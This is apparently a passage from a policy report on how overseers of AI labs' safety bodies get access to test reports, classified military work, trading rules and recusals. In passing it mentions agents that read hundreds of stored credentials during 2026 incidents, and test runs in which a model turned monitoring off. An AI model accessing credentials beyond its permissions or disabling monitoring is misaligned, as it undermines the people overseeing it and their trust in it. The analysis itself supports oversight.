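A company that lets hundreds of engineers read a report has a weak security case for hiding it from the people who oversee the model. When 500 employees can already open a test report, sharing it with five risky overseers raises the chance of a leak by only 1.5 percentage points. But if only ten people know how to exploit a flaw, telling the same five overseers more than triples the chance of a leak.

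The worry that part-time members are easier targets has some basis. They have other jobs and travel a lot, and the company's security team may not control the laptops they use. A foreign intelligence service might well choose to attack a trustee's personal email rather than Anthropic's network. But a company can lend members secure laptops, or have them read the most sensitive papers at its offices. Some members may also be more careful than the average engineer. A retired head of the National Security Agency, for example, presumably knows how to spot a suspicious email attachment.

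Information can also leak from the company's own systems. During the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. The company still has reason to be careful about what it shows committee members, but a fair comparison has to include the risk that the information would leak anyway.

Whoever writes a summary decides what the overseer learns from it. This is the problem with the claim about summaries, which is the most tempting of the three because members have no time to read everything. A manager could describe the three bad runs in 1,000 from the launch example by writing that the model "left monitoring on in 99.7% of runs". The sentence is true, but a busy reader might take it as good news. Another summary of the same test could begin with the three failures and estimate how many there would be each day after launch.

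Members could use summaries more safely if they chose some of the underlying records to check. Suppose managers summarize 200 test reports and ten of the summaries are misleading. If the committee picks 20 reports at random and compares each with its summary, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Managers would not know which reports the committee would pick, so they would have a reason to write all the summaries honestly. The committee would read only a tenth of the reports, but it would need permission to see any report it picked.

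Together, the premises justify keeping weights and working exploits from almost everyone, including overseers. They also justify restricting test findings to secure laptops and reading rooms, but not letting managers decide which findings an overseer may read.

### Classified work and the Pentagon contract

Classified work is the hardest case because the law can stop a company from telling an overseer what it wants to share. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need to know it. An employee who told an uncleared trustee about a classified incident could be committing a crime, and no agreement between Anthropic and the Trust could change that.

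OpenAI took on such work in February 2026, after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed. The Intercept (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit autonomous weapons and domestic spying, and that President Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls. The company says this software lets it verify independently that nobody crosses those lines. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies,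 such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

OpenAI gave this checking role to employees with security clearances. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes them as working with government personnel, and OpenAI promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the SSC, the Foundation or either board. It is unclear whether anyone on the SSC could lawfully hear the details if a cleared researcher found that the safety software had failed during a military operation.

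It is not public whether the SSC reviewed the contract. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to reveal whether the committee had reviewed and influenced it. The committee's approval right covers safety practices in deploying models, which seem to include the choice of safeguards for a military network. OpenAI could argue that a ban on domestic surveillance concerns a customer's behavior rather than a model's safety. That argument is much weaker for the safety software, which OpenAI presents as a central protection.

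A committee of part-time members had little time to review the deal. OpenAI published its account the day after reaching the agreement and changed the terms two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, and that nobody had yet formally signed the revised deal. The SSC could have reviewed the draft before the signing if someone had sent it a copy.

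Clearance law would not explain a complete lack of review. OpenAI published parts of the contract, so the committee could have read those. Uncleared members could also have examined how the model performed in ordinary safety tests and how the safety software was supposed to work. They probably could not have reviewed the military's requests, the model's answers or any incident that revealed an operation.

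Some members may already have clearances. Paul Nakasone spent his career in military intelligence, and Christiano has worked in government on evaluating AI models' national security capabilities. Chris Stubbs, who is on the Trust, advises the government through JASON, whose members often work on classified problems. But a clearance for one job does not entitle its holder to see everything at the same level of secrecy. The government would still have to accept that the member needed to know about this contract.

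The Defense Department's rules for contractors also let a company formally exclude directors, or a parent organization, from its classified information. The board's resolution usually declares that those excluded cannot adversely affect how the company performs classified contracts. Such a declaration would be awkward at OpenAI, because the Foundation chooses the PBC's directors and the SSC can halt a model. Whether OpenAI has used this procedure is unconfirmed.

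The obvious remedy is to get clearances for at least two members of each body, so that they could check each other's judgment. But clearances can take months, and the government decides who gets them, so it would be choosing who could oversee its own supplier. The administration that ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools would have a large say in whether Anthropic's trustees could learn about classified work.

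An uncleared committee could instead ask the cleared researchers for an unclassified report. The government would normally check the report for secrets before release, so the company and its government customer would both be deciding what the committee learned. Even a short report could be useful if the researchers had to answer the same questions every month, such as whether the safeguards had failed and whether anyone had asked to weaken them. If the researchers suddenly refused to answer a question they had always answered, the committee would learn that something had changed.

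### Trading rules after a stock listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its trustees subject to rules that protect investors. A failed safety test could delay an important model and lower the share price, so news of the failure may count as material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A trustee who trades Anthropic's shares on such news, or passes it to someone who does, risks liability for insider trading.

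These rules restrict what trustees do with information more than what they can receive. Regulation FD, the US fair-disclosure rule, generally stops a listed company from privately giving material information to investment professionals, or to stockholders who are likely to trade on it. The Trust is a stockholder, but Class T stock has no public market and at most very limited economic rights, so it would be hard to argue that the Trust was likely to trade on a test report. The rule also exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic could remove any doubt by having each trustee sign such an agreement, if they haven't already.

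An outside expert who helps the trustees would also need to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy rules are more of an obstacle when the trustees need other stockholders' help, which they might to reach the minimum shareholding needed to sue over the company's public benefit. They could not safely tell a pension fund what had gone wrong in a test unless the fund agreed to keep it secret. Many funds would rather not be told, because they would then have to stop trading the shares until the news was public or out of date.

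Trustees may also have to be careful when trading shares in other companies. In 2024 a jury found a drug company's employee liable for insider trading after he used news about his employer to buy options in a similar company. If a trustee learned that Anthropic was about to delay a major model and then sold shares in one of Anthropic's suppliers, they might face a similar accusation.

The Foundation would have a harder time if OpenAI listed its shares, because it might want to sell some of its stake to pay for grants. Suppose it planned to sell $1 billion of stock in March, and the SSC learned on 1 March that the next model had failed a test. The Foundation would probably have to postpone the sale until OpenAI announced the problem or the information stopped being important. If the committee were always well informed, the Foundation might have few days on which it could safely sell.

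The Foundation could arrange its sales in advance, under a plan that fixes dates and amounts at a time when it has no important unpublished information. American law provides a defense for sales under such plans, subject to conditions such as a waiting period. The SSC could then keep asking questions without interrupting the grants. This would be better than telling the Foundation less about safety so that it could trade more freely.

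A stock market listing can also make confidential documents public. Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the Trust's information agreement is one of them, investors and the public can check whether it has an exception for security.

### Conflicts of interest and recusals

A member can also lose access to information because of another job. If that job creates a conflict of interest in a particular matter, the member may have to recuse themselves. This may mean giving up only their vote, or also leaving the meeting and returning the papers.

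Christiano's recusals restrict his government work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, not his work on the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation announced that they cover all model evaluations as well as matters involving OpenAI. This appears to include evaluations of other companies' models.

The announcement doesn't mention recusals from the committee's business, but he might need some. If the SSC discussed a dispute between OpenAI and the center, he would be advising one side and overseeing the other. He may also know things from his government work that would help the committee but that he has promised not to share, such as a weakness that evaluators found in a rival's model. The same could apply to anything confidential he learned about Anthropic as one of its trustees.

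Two of the directors who sit on both OpenAI boards have another kind of conflict. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Either might want a new model early for his company, which could make him less willing to support a delay. OpenAI has not disclosed its conflict-of-interest policy in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have to leave a discussion about a launch or only declare the connection.

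Recusal can deprive a small committee of expertise. If Christiano had to leave a discussion of a safety test, Kolter would be the only AI researcher known to be in the room. For some conflicts, it would be enough for Christiano to abstain from voting. He could still read the test report and answer the other members' questions, as long as everyone knew about his other job.
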